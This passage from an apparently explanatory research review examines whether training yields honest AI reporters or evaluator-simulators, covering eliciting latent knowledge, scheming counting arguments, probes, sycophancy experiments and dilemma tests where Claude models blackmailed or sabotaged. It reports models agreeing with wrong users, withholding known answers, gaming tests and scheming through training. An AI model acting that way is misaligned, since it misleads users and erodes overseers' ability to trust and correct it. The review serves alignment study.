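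Bottman and Oblomkov removed the dip in one run by training only on buggy programs. The model was catching 92% of them by step 10, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily can have a similar effect. The formulas give a maximum ratio of about 2.2 for code. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, while catching 93% and 87% of the buggy ones. Those models had become more likely to label a program "buggy", which looks like honesty in a test that uses only buggy programs.

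### Training generously before cutting the reward

The race suggests starting with a generous honest reward and cutting it later. The generous reward gives the model time to improve its certificates and gives κ time to fall. The developers can then cut the reward to a level that would have made an untrained model collapse or dip, because the outcome now depends on the model's current success rate.

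In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the main logic model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps and didn't dip deeply, as models that started at 0.95 did. By then it was producing valid certificates 87% of the time, so honesty earned slightly more than bluffing. On the harder puzzles, they first rewarded only valid certificates, then cut the ratio to 0.92. Three runs ended at 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained at 0.92 from the start.

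### What the collapsed models still represent

A linear probe could still recover the right answer after a collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of the main logic model. When one derivable and one underivable puzzle were picked at random, the probe gave the derivable one the higher score 92–99% of the time.

However, the probe's scores for the underivable puzzles had shifted upwards, so with its original cutoff it called 55–98% of them derivable, just as the model did. Its ranking of the puzzles still held, but someone who didn't know the right answers would have to find a new cutoff before using the probe to read the truth from the model.

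The experiments were limited to models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps on one artificial logic task, one code task and school mathematics. Each code run used one random seed, and near the threshold, runs that differed only in their seed could end very differently. The version of GRPO also matters. These runs didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that doing so would lower the threshold on the main logic task to about *r* = *b*, or a ratio of 0.77.

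The evaluator who can't inspect the damp wall also has no checker. As with the lottery, the reward she gives the honest answer won't rise when the model gets better at finding out whether the wall is damp.

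## Is there reason to expect the honest solution to win a tie?

When honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias. Most theoretical arguments about that bias rest on the assumption that training favours solutions that are short to write down or quick to run, so the question is whether honesty is shorter or quicker than the alternatives. Developers can strengthen this bias with a *regulariser*, a penalty on something other than wrong answers, such as the number of steps a reporter takes. If the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator from the vault example both answer every training question correctly, even a tiny penalty of this kind can determine which one training produces.

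### Is it cheaper to report the truth or to imitate a viewer?

Christiano and colleagues first give a reason to expect the honest reporter to be simpler. The predictor has already inferred what is happening in the vault, so the honest reporter only needs a dictionary linking each human concept to the predictor's variables. The simulator needs the evaluator's entire picture of the world, including how her concepts depend on one another, because it has to draw the conclusions she would draw from the footage. The difference should be larger if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow topic, such as the location of diamonds, because the honest reporter then needs only a few dictionary entries while the simulator still needs the whole picture.

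The premise that the dictionary is short is weak, because the dictionary can keep growing as developers build larger predictors, even though the evaluator's picture of the world stays the same size. For example, a reporter could fairly easily say how many people are in a room if the predictor represented solid objects. If the predictor represented molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer would make the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that physics has only so many layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

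Whether the honest reporter is shorter than the simulator can depend on the size of the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 50 million bits to write down and the honest reporter's dictionary takes 5 bits for each variable in the predictor. The honest reporter is then ten times shorter than the simulator if the predictor has 1 million variables, but ten times longer if it has 100 million. A learner with a strong preference for short programs would learn the honest reporter in the first case and the simulator in the second, even though the questions and rewards were the same.

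The argument from speed starts out like the argument from length. The simulator has to reason through the evaluator's understanding of the situation to answer even one question, while the honest reporter can look the answer up. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, looking something up could also be slow. A larger predictor has also done more reasoning, though, which the honest reporter can reuse and the simulator may have to repeat. This gives honesty an advantage in speed that it doesn't have in length.

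This advantage matters only if the training questions require a lot of reasoning. If the evaluator's conclusions are easy to compute from the footage, then the simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, and with a large enough predictor the honest reporter will be slower. Harder questions help only if the predictor can work out the answers. An encrypted message on the vault's wall, for example, would take the predictor far too long to decode, so the honest reporter would have nothing to look up.

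Developers would need questions that people know the answers to, that the predictor has already used a lot of computation to solve, and that the simulator can't answer with less computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

### Truth in a model trained on text

A chatbot learns mainly from text, unlike the vault's predictor, which learns from cameras. Textbooks, weather reports and forum corrections all depend on the facts. A model that computes once whether a claim is true can use the result to predict all of these texts, so truth may be a prominent feature of its activations. Burns and colleagues had a similar hope when they searched for truth in activations without using labels.

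Truth might also be easy to specify once the model exists. Suppose the model has a million internal features that could each be used to answer yes-or-no questions, and one of them tracks the truth. Each well-chosen question with a known answer can rule out half of the remaining features. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 known answers would be enough to find the right one.

But people's beliefs also help predict what they write. The model may have an equally prominent feature for popular opinion, and 20 answers could single that out too. The premise that a simulator must do a lot of extra work to model the evaluator is much weaker for a chatbot than for a vault camera, because the chatbot has already learned about people during pretraining. Christiano and colleagues suggest that language models may become harder to understand as they overtake people. It would then be less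 clear whether a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

Honesty may keep a small advantage. Writers disagree, so a simulator has to specify *whose* opinion to report, and an evaluator's mixture of expertise and misconceptions could take more bits to specify than the truth. But nobody has a general argument that it must take more.

### Attempts to make dishonesty more expensive

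Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's prize competition tried to change the relative penalties on honest and dishonest reporting. One builds on the view, which the organisation describes as common among machine learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. Developers would start with a simple predictor, for which honest reporting should incur the smallest penalty. They would then improve the predictor in small steps and penalise only the change in the reporter at each step. Making small revisions to an honest reporter should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator.

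The counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way to represent the world. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor could track every cell, or it could track "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Even if the second method has little influence on the predictions at first, the honest reporter needs a new dictionary for it. Adding a simulator for that part could take fewer resources, and the reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

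Other proposals tried to exploit the fact that a simulator relies on the footage and on a model of a person.

| Proposal | Why it should favour honesty | How dishonesty could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that differ between situations with identical footage | A simulator gives the same answer in both | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random number and picks any story that fits the footage |
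| Penalise a reporter that developers can easily adapt to predict people | A simulator contains a model of a person | The reporter's program is so scrambled that adapting it is no easier than starting again |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it still answers questions but no longer reveals the footage | A simulator needs the footage | The compression program simulates the viewer first and keeps only her conclusions |
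| Let the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms | An accurate description should get useful work done | The description includes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs |

Some of these counterexamples are more plausible than others. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that the dishonest compression program could run in practice, since the obvious version has to list every possible state of the world. It expected the best practical version to translate honestly in some places and imitate a person in others.

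Many of the counterexamples also share the assumption that the simulator is much shorter and faster than the honest reporter. Adding random numbers or a scrambled program makes the simulator a little longer or slower, but it keeps its advantage. Because the counterexamples assume this advantage, the competition produced no evidence that it exists in real models. The results suggest that the proposed penalties can't overcome a large difference in length and speed, though they might be enough if the difference were small. The same assumption defeats the idea of training many reporters and keeping those that agree, because if training tends to produce simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators and will agree with each other.

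One penalty from the original vault report looks more promising in ordinary cases. An honest dictionary works with only one predictor, because it depends on what each variable means there, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that produces footage. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator can avoid the penalty by outputting nonsense unless it has the expected predictor, but to check this it must store a description of that predictor. The description is short if the predictor is, say, a vast physics simulation that follows a few simple laws, but long if the predictor is far more complicated than the reporter, which Christiano and colleagues think is the typical case.

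### Does it matter that most solutions are dishonest?

A different argument depends only on the number of solutions. For 100 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers, and only one is honest throughout. If training produced a model at random from those that fit the checkable questions, it would almost never produce the honest one.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* makes a similar argument about *schemers*, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. More of the possible goals therefore lead to scheming, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming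 a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something about training rules it out.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning leads to false predictions. They describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost every one of those functions gives wrong answers on new problems. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to fail to learn addition, but such networks do learn it.

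They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The 2026 blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

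In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that they should have counted programs. Different programs can carry out the same function, and simple functions have more of them. Suppose programs are *L* bits long and a solution depends on only *k* bits. The rest can take any value, so 2^(*L*−*k*) of the 2^*L* programs implement the solution, a share of 2^(−*k*). A solution that needs ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many programs. Addition takes far fewer bits than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. On this view, counting programs amounts to preferring simple solutions.

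Byrnes still thought the corrected count favours bad goals, because "pick a goal at random" is itself a short instruction. His one concession was that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story. But he thought this might matter very little in a powerful system.

In the tie between honesty and simulation, the corrected count removes nearly all of the 10³⁰ sets of answers, since most are long lists of arbitrary errors. This leaves a few short rules to compare, such as "report what you believe" and "say what the evaluator would say". The fact that neural networks learn addition is no reason to expect one of these rules over the other, because both continue the pattern in the training labels.

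Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it detects an opportunity. This is a reasonable point about schemers, but an evaluation simulator needs no such change because it follows the same rule during and after training.

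The objection to simplicity arguments applies to both sides. If a solution is "simple" because it has a short name in a language that gives short names to likely solutions, then calling honesty simple only repeats the claim that it is likely. Checking that claim requires studying the training process. In the discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author compares this to evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but it isn't hard to create a selection process that favours legs. The author still accepts that counting solutions provides some evidence, but less when the count is further from how developers actually train these systems.

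### Coherence as a short description

A pretrained model offers a concrete way to measure simplicity, because a set of answers that it finds likely takes few bits to describe. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use this to explain why methods such as internal coherence maximization can improve accuracy without new labels. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as

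Σ log₂ P(answer *n* | answers 1 to *n* − 1).

If the order of the answers doesn't matter, coherence is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the whole set. For example, a set with probability 1/8 has a coherence of −3 and takes 3 bits to describe.

The most coherent set of answers isn't always made up of the most popular ones. In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose both, so mayonnaise with both is the more coherent set. In the same way, a true answer that few people give could win if it fits well with other true answers, but so could a rare falsehood that fits well with other falsehoods.

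To connect coherence with accuracy, suppose developers know the right answers to *N* questions, picked at random from a larger set. A set of answers that takes *K* bits to describe has some accuracy on the known questions and some accuracy on all of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

√[(2*K* + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2*N*)].

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 5%, the limit is 10 percentage points for a 100-bit description and 32 for a 1,000-bit one. Preferring short descriptions is therefore a form of regularisation, since it reduces the risk of choosing answers that fit the known questions but fail on the rest.

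Their main result, Theorem 5.5, gives a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the model used to measure length is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data. They conclude that a pretrained model is the best available choice because it has learned from the largest sample.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that the order of the answers doesn't affect their total probability, which holds only approximately for language models. Another is that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. For a 100-bit description, log₂(1/δ) might be 1,000, so the guarantee fails with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Keeping the corresponding term in the bound below 10 percentage points then takes 200,000 known answers. With that many, a pretrained model that is 50 bits closer to the data raises the guarantee by only half a percentage point. Qiu and colleagues note that maximising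 a lower bound doesn't make this the best regulariser in practice, and that they haven't tested it against others. They offer only a conjecture about when optimising coherence alone, without a separate term for the known answers, is equivalent.

A more basic obstacle to using the theorem for honesty is that it assumes the questions with known answers are a random sample of all questions, whereas people can label only the ones they can check. Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions have nothing in common with the ones used to train the model.

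The pretrained model also approximates what people write, including their misconceptions. To the objection that coherence could favour a conspiracy theory, Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so have long descriptions, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the best set of answers. A mistake that nearly everyone makes would contradict very little of the data. Christiano and colleagues had similar doubts about penalising a reporter for inconsistencies between its answers. They suspected that some dishonest strategy could always pass the consistency checks, because people seem to need a preference for simplicity as well as consistency to choose between competing explanations.

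### Lying and being mistaken

Simplicity can also fail to identify the right explanation of an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out her values. The observer has to infer both a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and errors. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

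They prove that three absurd explanations are always among the shortest.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She picks the best action every time |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She picks the worst action every time |

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three add only a few lines of code. The result holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Reversing an explanation also provably adds almost no code, because putting a minus sign in front of both her wants and her planner leaves her behaviour the same.

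The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove. It has to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the planner in the first row doesn't use her preferences and so takes no longer to run than computing her behaviour directly. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value and how they reason, which observation alone can't supply.

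An AI system's answers depend on what it believes and how it reports those beliefs, both of which are hidden. Three different models can give the same answers to every possible question. One shares the evaluator's mistakes and reports its beliefs honestly, another knows the truth but says what the evaluator would say, and a third believes the opposite of what the evaluator believes and reverses every answer. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether the model is lying or mistaken, and preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the third model.

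The analogy is weaker when training selects between an honest reporter and a simulator of a fallible evaluator, because the two give different answers outside the training set and so aren't rival explanations of the same behaviour. Their lengths can also differ by millions of bits, as in the dictionary example, so a preference for simplicity may well determine which one training produces, though it won't necessarily favour the honest one.

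Developers can also look inside an AI system, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only if he has two particular cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. She decides to match his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two aims are opposites here, but they lead to the same action.

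If Alice were a program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and so learn which aim it has. But this works only if variables named "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" stand for those things, and a neural network's activations have no names.

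## Which solution do models learn when several fit equally well?

Arguments from simplicity and from counting solutions give no firm reason to expect models to learn honesty when a dishonest solution fits equally well, so researchers have run experiments. They typically train on data that fits two rules equally well, such as "say what is true" and "agree with the user", then test on cases where the rules give different answers. Most of these experiments train a probe on a model's activations or fine-tune a fairly small model. They can show that training sometimes produces the wrong rule, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in a leading chatbot.

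### A random word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can give any set of answers a perfect score, also tested which answers it finds in practice. Each contrast pair contained the same film review twice, labelled once as "positive" and once as "negative". They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half.

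CCS classified the reviews well on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell to chance after Farquhar and colleagues added the words. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. Many of the CCS probes learned to separate Banana from Shed perfectly while others did not, although only their starting weights differed. Two simpler methods also separated the words. One takes the direction in which the paired activations vary most, and the other sorts the activations into two clusters.

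In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, this time from nearly every starting point. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the label at the end matched the word Alice had used, rather than her opinion itself. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

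In the version closest to an evaluation simulator, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. The task was to name a text's topic, and the prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, and the rest gave the right one. A probe's starting weights determined which of the two it gave. Accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer for companies.

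Even ordinary changes to the prompt affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose when the prompt told a fictional professor to take each question literally and avoid myths. Developers who didn't know the right answers couldn't tell which prompt to trust. The effect was less consistent in other models.

Probes trained on the right answers did well in all of these experiments, so the models still represented the truth. But Farquhar and colleagues planted most of the distractions themselves, so these results don't show how often something in ordinary data would be more prominent than truth.

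### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Some methods used no labels:

- asking the model directly
- *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, and labels them again
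- CCS, and the simpler method that looks for the direction of greatest variation.

Another method was to train a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would carry over to harder subjects. Probes trained on the right answers for the task itself served as a comparison.

The unsupervised probes had two advantages that a developer would not have when nobody can check the answers. Canavan and colleagues used the right answers to decide which side of each probe meant "true", and they read the activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on unmodified mathematics problems.

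Models can learn to track something more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues showed a model a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and asked it to identify the correct one. When the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When one solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when one solution's tense was changed, most stayed within 2.

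A 10-point drop in accuracy can result from a lot of deference. A method that normally gets 80% of the problems right would fall to 70% if it repeated the professor's answer on a third of them, because the professor is right half the time (⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%).

The drop was more serious on statements from PolitiFact, a website that checks politicians' claims. Every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's labels still did when the prompt asked whether it was true. In a similar test on comments from news sites, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods detected toxicity at least as well.

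These failures have different causes. For CCS, truth and politics satisfy the training objective equally well. The probe trained on number comparisons had correct labels, but none of those comparisons involved a professor or a political party. As in the vault example, correct labels on easy cases couldn't distinguish "true" from "what a trusted person would say".

**Unbalanced training data.** Someone looking for malicious behaviour will usually have many safe examples and few harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. They measured how often each method scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would give 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 75%. With the larger Llama model, the probe trained on number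 comparisons reached 87%, because the imbalance didn't affect its training data. With the smaller model it reached only 67%, below the 75% that CCS could reach with balanced data.

In this dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A probe could therefore also classify some of the safe sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style.

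On the mathematics problems, CCS did significantly worse when all its training solutions were correct, as expected, but about as well as usual or better when they were all wrong. The second result is surprising because CCS subtracts each group's average when it prepares its data. If every solution is wrong, then every text that calls a solution right is false and every text that calls one wrong is true, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the information about truth survived.

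**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and the value judgements in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variance in the scores came from the mathematics problems:

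½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (difference in averages)²].

This measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% as the political scores cluster around the mathematical average. Every method without labels for this task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. If the two sets had equal averages, 60% would mean that the political scores were still about 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. The methods gave nearly as confident scores on gun rights as on arithmetic. In one example, CCS had mainly learned which dataset each item came from.

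Canavan and colleagues had hoped that combining methods would help. They trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labelled questions together, so that the labels might rule out the wrong features. They also combined up to 256 probes, on the theory that at least one would track the truth. They weighted these probes either by accuracy on the easy questions or by agreement, reversing any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples.

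Combining probes sometimes helped. Ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation were the only methods that tracked whether political claims were accurate more closely than which way they leaned. But no combination did well on all three tests. Weighting probes by agreement also has a weakness here, because most of them could agree by tracking political leaning instead of accuracy.

The study didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so it doesn't fully cover internal coherence maximization. But bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute, had the same difficulties.

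### From easy questions to hard ones

Early results on training with easy questions were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the right answers in those cases, even on problems harder than the ones they were trained on.

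*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found less carry-over between difficulty levels when it measured difficulty more finely. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels, with difficulty estimated from models' own results. Training on one level helped less the further the test questions were from that level, whether harder or easier, and this held across several model families and sizes. Developers who can label only the easiest questions may therefore see little improvement on the hardest ones. But a model can fail a hard question because it doesn't know the answer, so these results don't show whether models report what they do know.

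In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) came closer to separating knowledge from reporting. In 814 training runs, they used reinforcement learning to teach models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The grader gave 1 point for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With an accurate grader, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

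Correct grading taught the models little about new questions. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with the untrained model, which they had abstain equally often, on the questions where its 32 sampled answers agreed least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline on a 100-point scale. After allowing for changes that training causes anyway, Yue and Vance estimated that a knowledgeable grader corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Training had mainly taught the models to use their existing uncertainty without sampling 32 answers.

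The graders' biases about whole categories carried over much better. One AI grader, set to accept only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be right, gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic and so rejected it. The Llama model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it could previously name, including that of the Roman Empire. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

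To check whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient grader's decisions and changed only those twelve. The model refused questions about 5% of the former capitals it had known when all twelve answers counted as right, and 90% when all twelve counted as wrong.

When Yue and Vance prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions about capitals that it had refused. Like the collapsed models that Bottman and Oblomkov probed, it still had the answers but had stopped giving them, so its "I don't know" was arguably dishonest.

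On those twelve training questions, honesty earned less than refusal, so there was no tie. But the feedback didn't determine how the model should handle questions about the Roman Empire. The model learned a rule about former states, though twelve separate exceptions would also have fit the feedback. The usual measures would have missed this. Models trained with the strict graders withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6. They differed only in which questions they refused. A majority vote of five AI graders didn't help, because the graders were uncertain about the same answers.

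### Users who are always right

Some experiments train a model on cases where truth and approval agree, then test it on cases where they differ. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the user in each training example proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on responses that praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. A model that checks the answer and a model that always agrees would both fit this data.

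When users later proposed wrong answers, the trained model often confirmed them. This isn't very surprising, because the training responses put the confirmation before the working. To answer honestly, the model would have had to check the arithmetic before writing any of it down, which is much harder for a small model than agreeing.

Wichers and colleagues then added a sentence to the training prompts telling the model that the user was correct, and removed it after training. Most sentences of this kind reduced false agreement. They attribute this to the model learning to agree *when told to*, which gives it less reason to make agreement its normal behaviour. The effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

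They got a similar result with restaurant reviews. In training, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating from 0 to 2. When they reversed this pattern in the test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made many more mistakes than one trained without the pattern. When they told the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Both experiments used fine-tuning on example answers, so they show which rule a model learns by imitation, but not which rule it would learn from rewards.

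Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, with nearly equal average rewards for honesty and flattery. A user proposes an answer to a simple addition problem, and the model says whether it is right. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* represents how easily flattery sways the evaluator. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If *s* was evenly spread over that range, the two responses earned the same reward on average.

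| When the user is wrong | Reward for correcting the user | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest evaluator in training (*s* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Most suggestible evaluator in training (*s* = 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average, if the model isn't told *s* | 1 | 1 |

The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had a false-agreement rate of 47.4% before training. After training without being told *s*, it averaged 47.9% over nine runs. This is what we would expect if the reward didn't determine which solution the model learned and its behavior stayed roughly the same.

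Harris and colleagues then stated the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt. This broke the tie, since honesty now earned more with strict evaluators and agreement earned more with suggestible ones. When they tested the model with a description of a completely strict evaluator, which it had never seen in training, the average rate of agreement fell to 21.6%. Random descriptions that didn't match the reward had no such effect. However, the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine runs, and in the other three it kept agreeing as before. The task also left the model few other rules to learn, since it used one-digit sums and allowed only two replies.

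In one study, consistency training usually failed to reduce agreement with wrong users in models that had already learned to agree. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used the same kind of always-right user to make open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters agree with wrong answers. They then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across different samples or different wordings of a question. Agreement with wrong users fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

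The same methods more often reduced other kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing code that games its tests. Africa and Mani suggest that gaming a test takes a different form each time, so requiring consistency disrupts it, while agreeing with the user is a stable habit. This fits the argument that consistency alone can't identify the truth.

Among the Llama models, consistency training raised false agreement by an average of 19.8 percentage points in those trained only to predict text, but barely changed it in those already trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't show how often training with a user who is always right makes a model sycophantic in the first place, because Africa and Mani left out the runs in which the model didn't become sycophantic.

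Using a probe to look for lies inside the model raises the same problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect lies that Llama 3.3 70B told to please a user. A probe trained on every kind of lie detected them all. The model's activations therefore did contain a signal that worked throughout, but the labels for the first five kinds didn't single it out. Probes also transferred better between factual and sycophantic lies in models that had only learned to predict text than in finished chatbots, which suggests that chatbot training made sycophantic lies harder to detect this way.

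### Equal scores on one test

If a model's starting point determines which of several equally good solutions it learns, developers can try to choose a better starting point. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on different documents before fine-tuning. Both sets of documents explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

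The first model came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations were consistent with both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each model learned. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a tie in this literature, but the documents came close to stating the intended value. Nobody has shown that such documents would work as well for teaching a model to "report what you believe" rather than "say what the evaluator believes".

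Developers also need to find out which solution a model learned, and they may not be able to tell from a good test score. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on several sets of examples.

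| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two sets of examples worked equally well on this test. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall on that audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had seen something similar in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often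 than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

The advice examples may have worked better because they taught reasons that apply elsewhere. The quality of the responses mattered too, since misbehaviour in the dilemmas rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. OpenAI has also found that training beneficial behaviour in one domain can improve alignment in unrelated ones.

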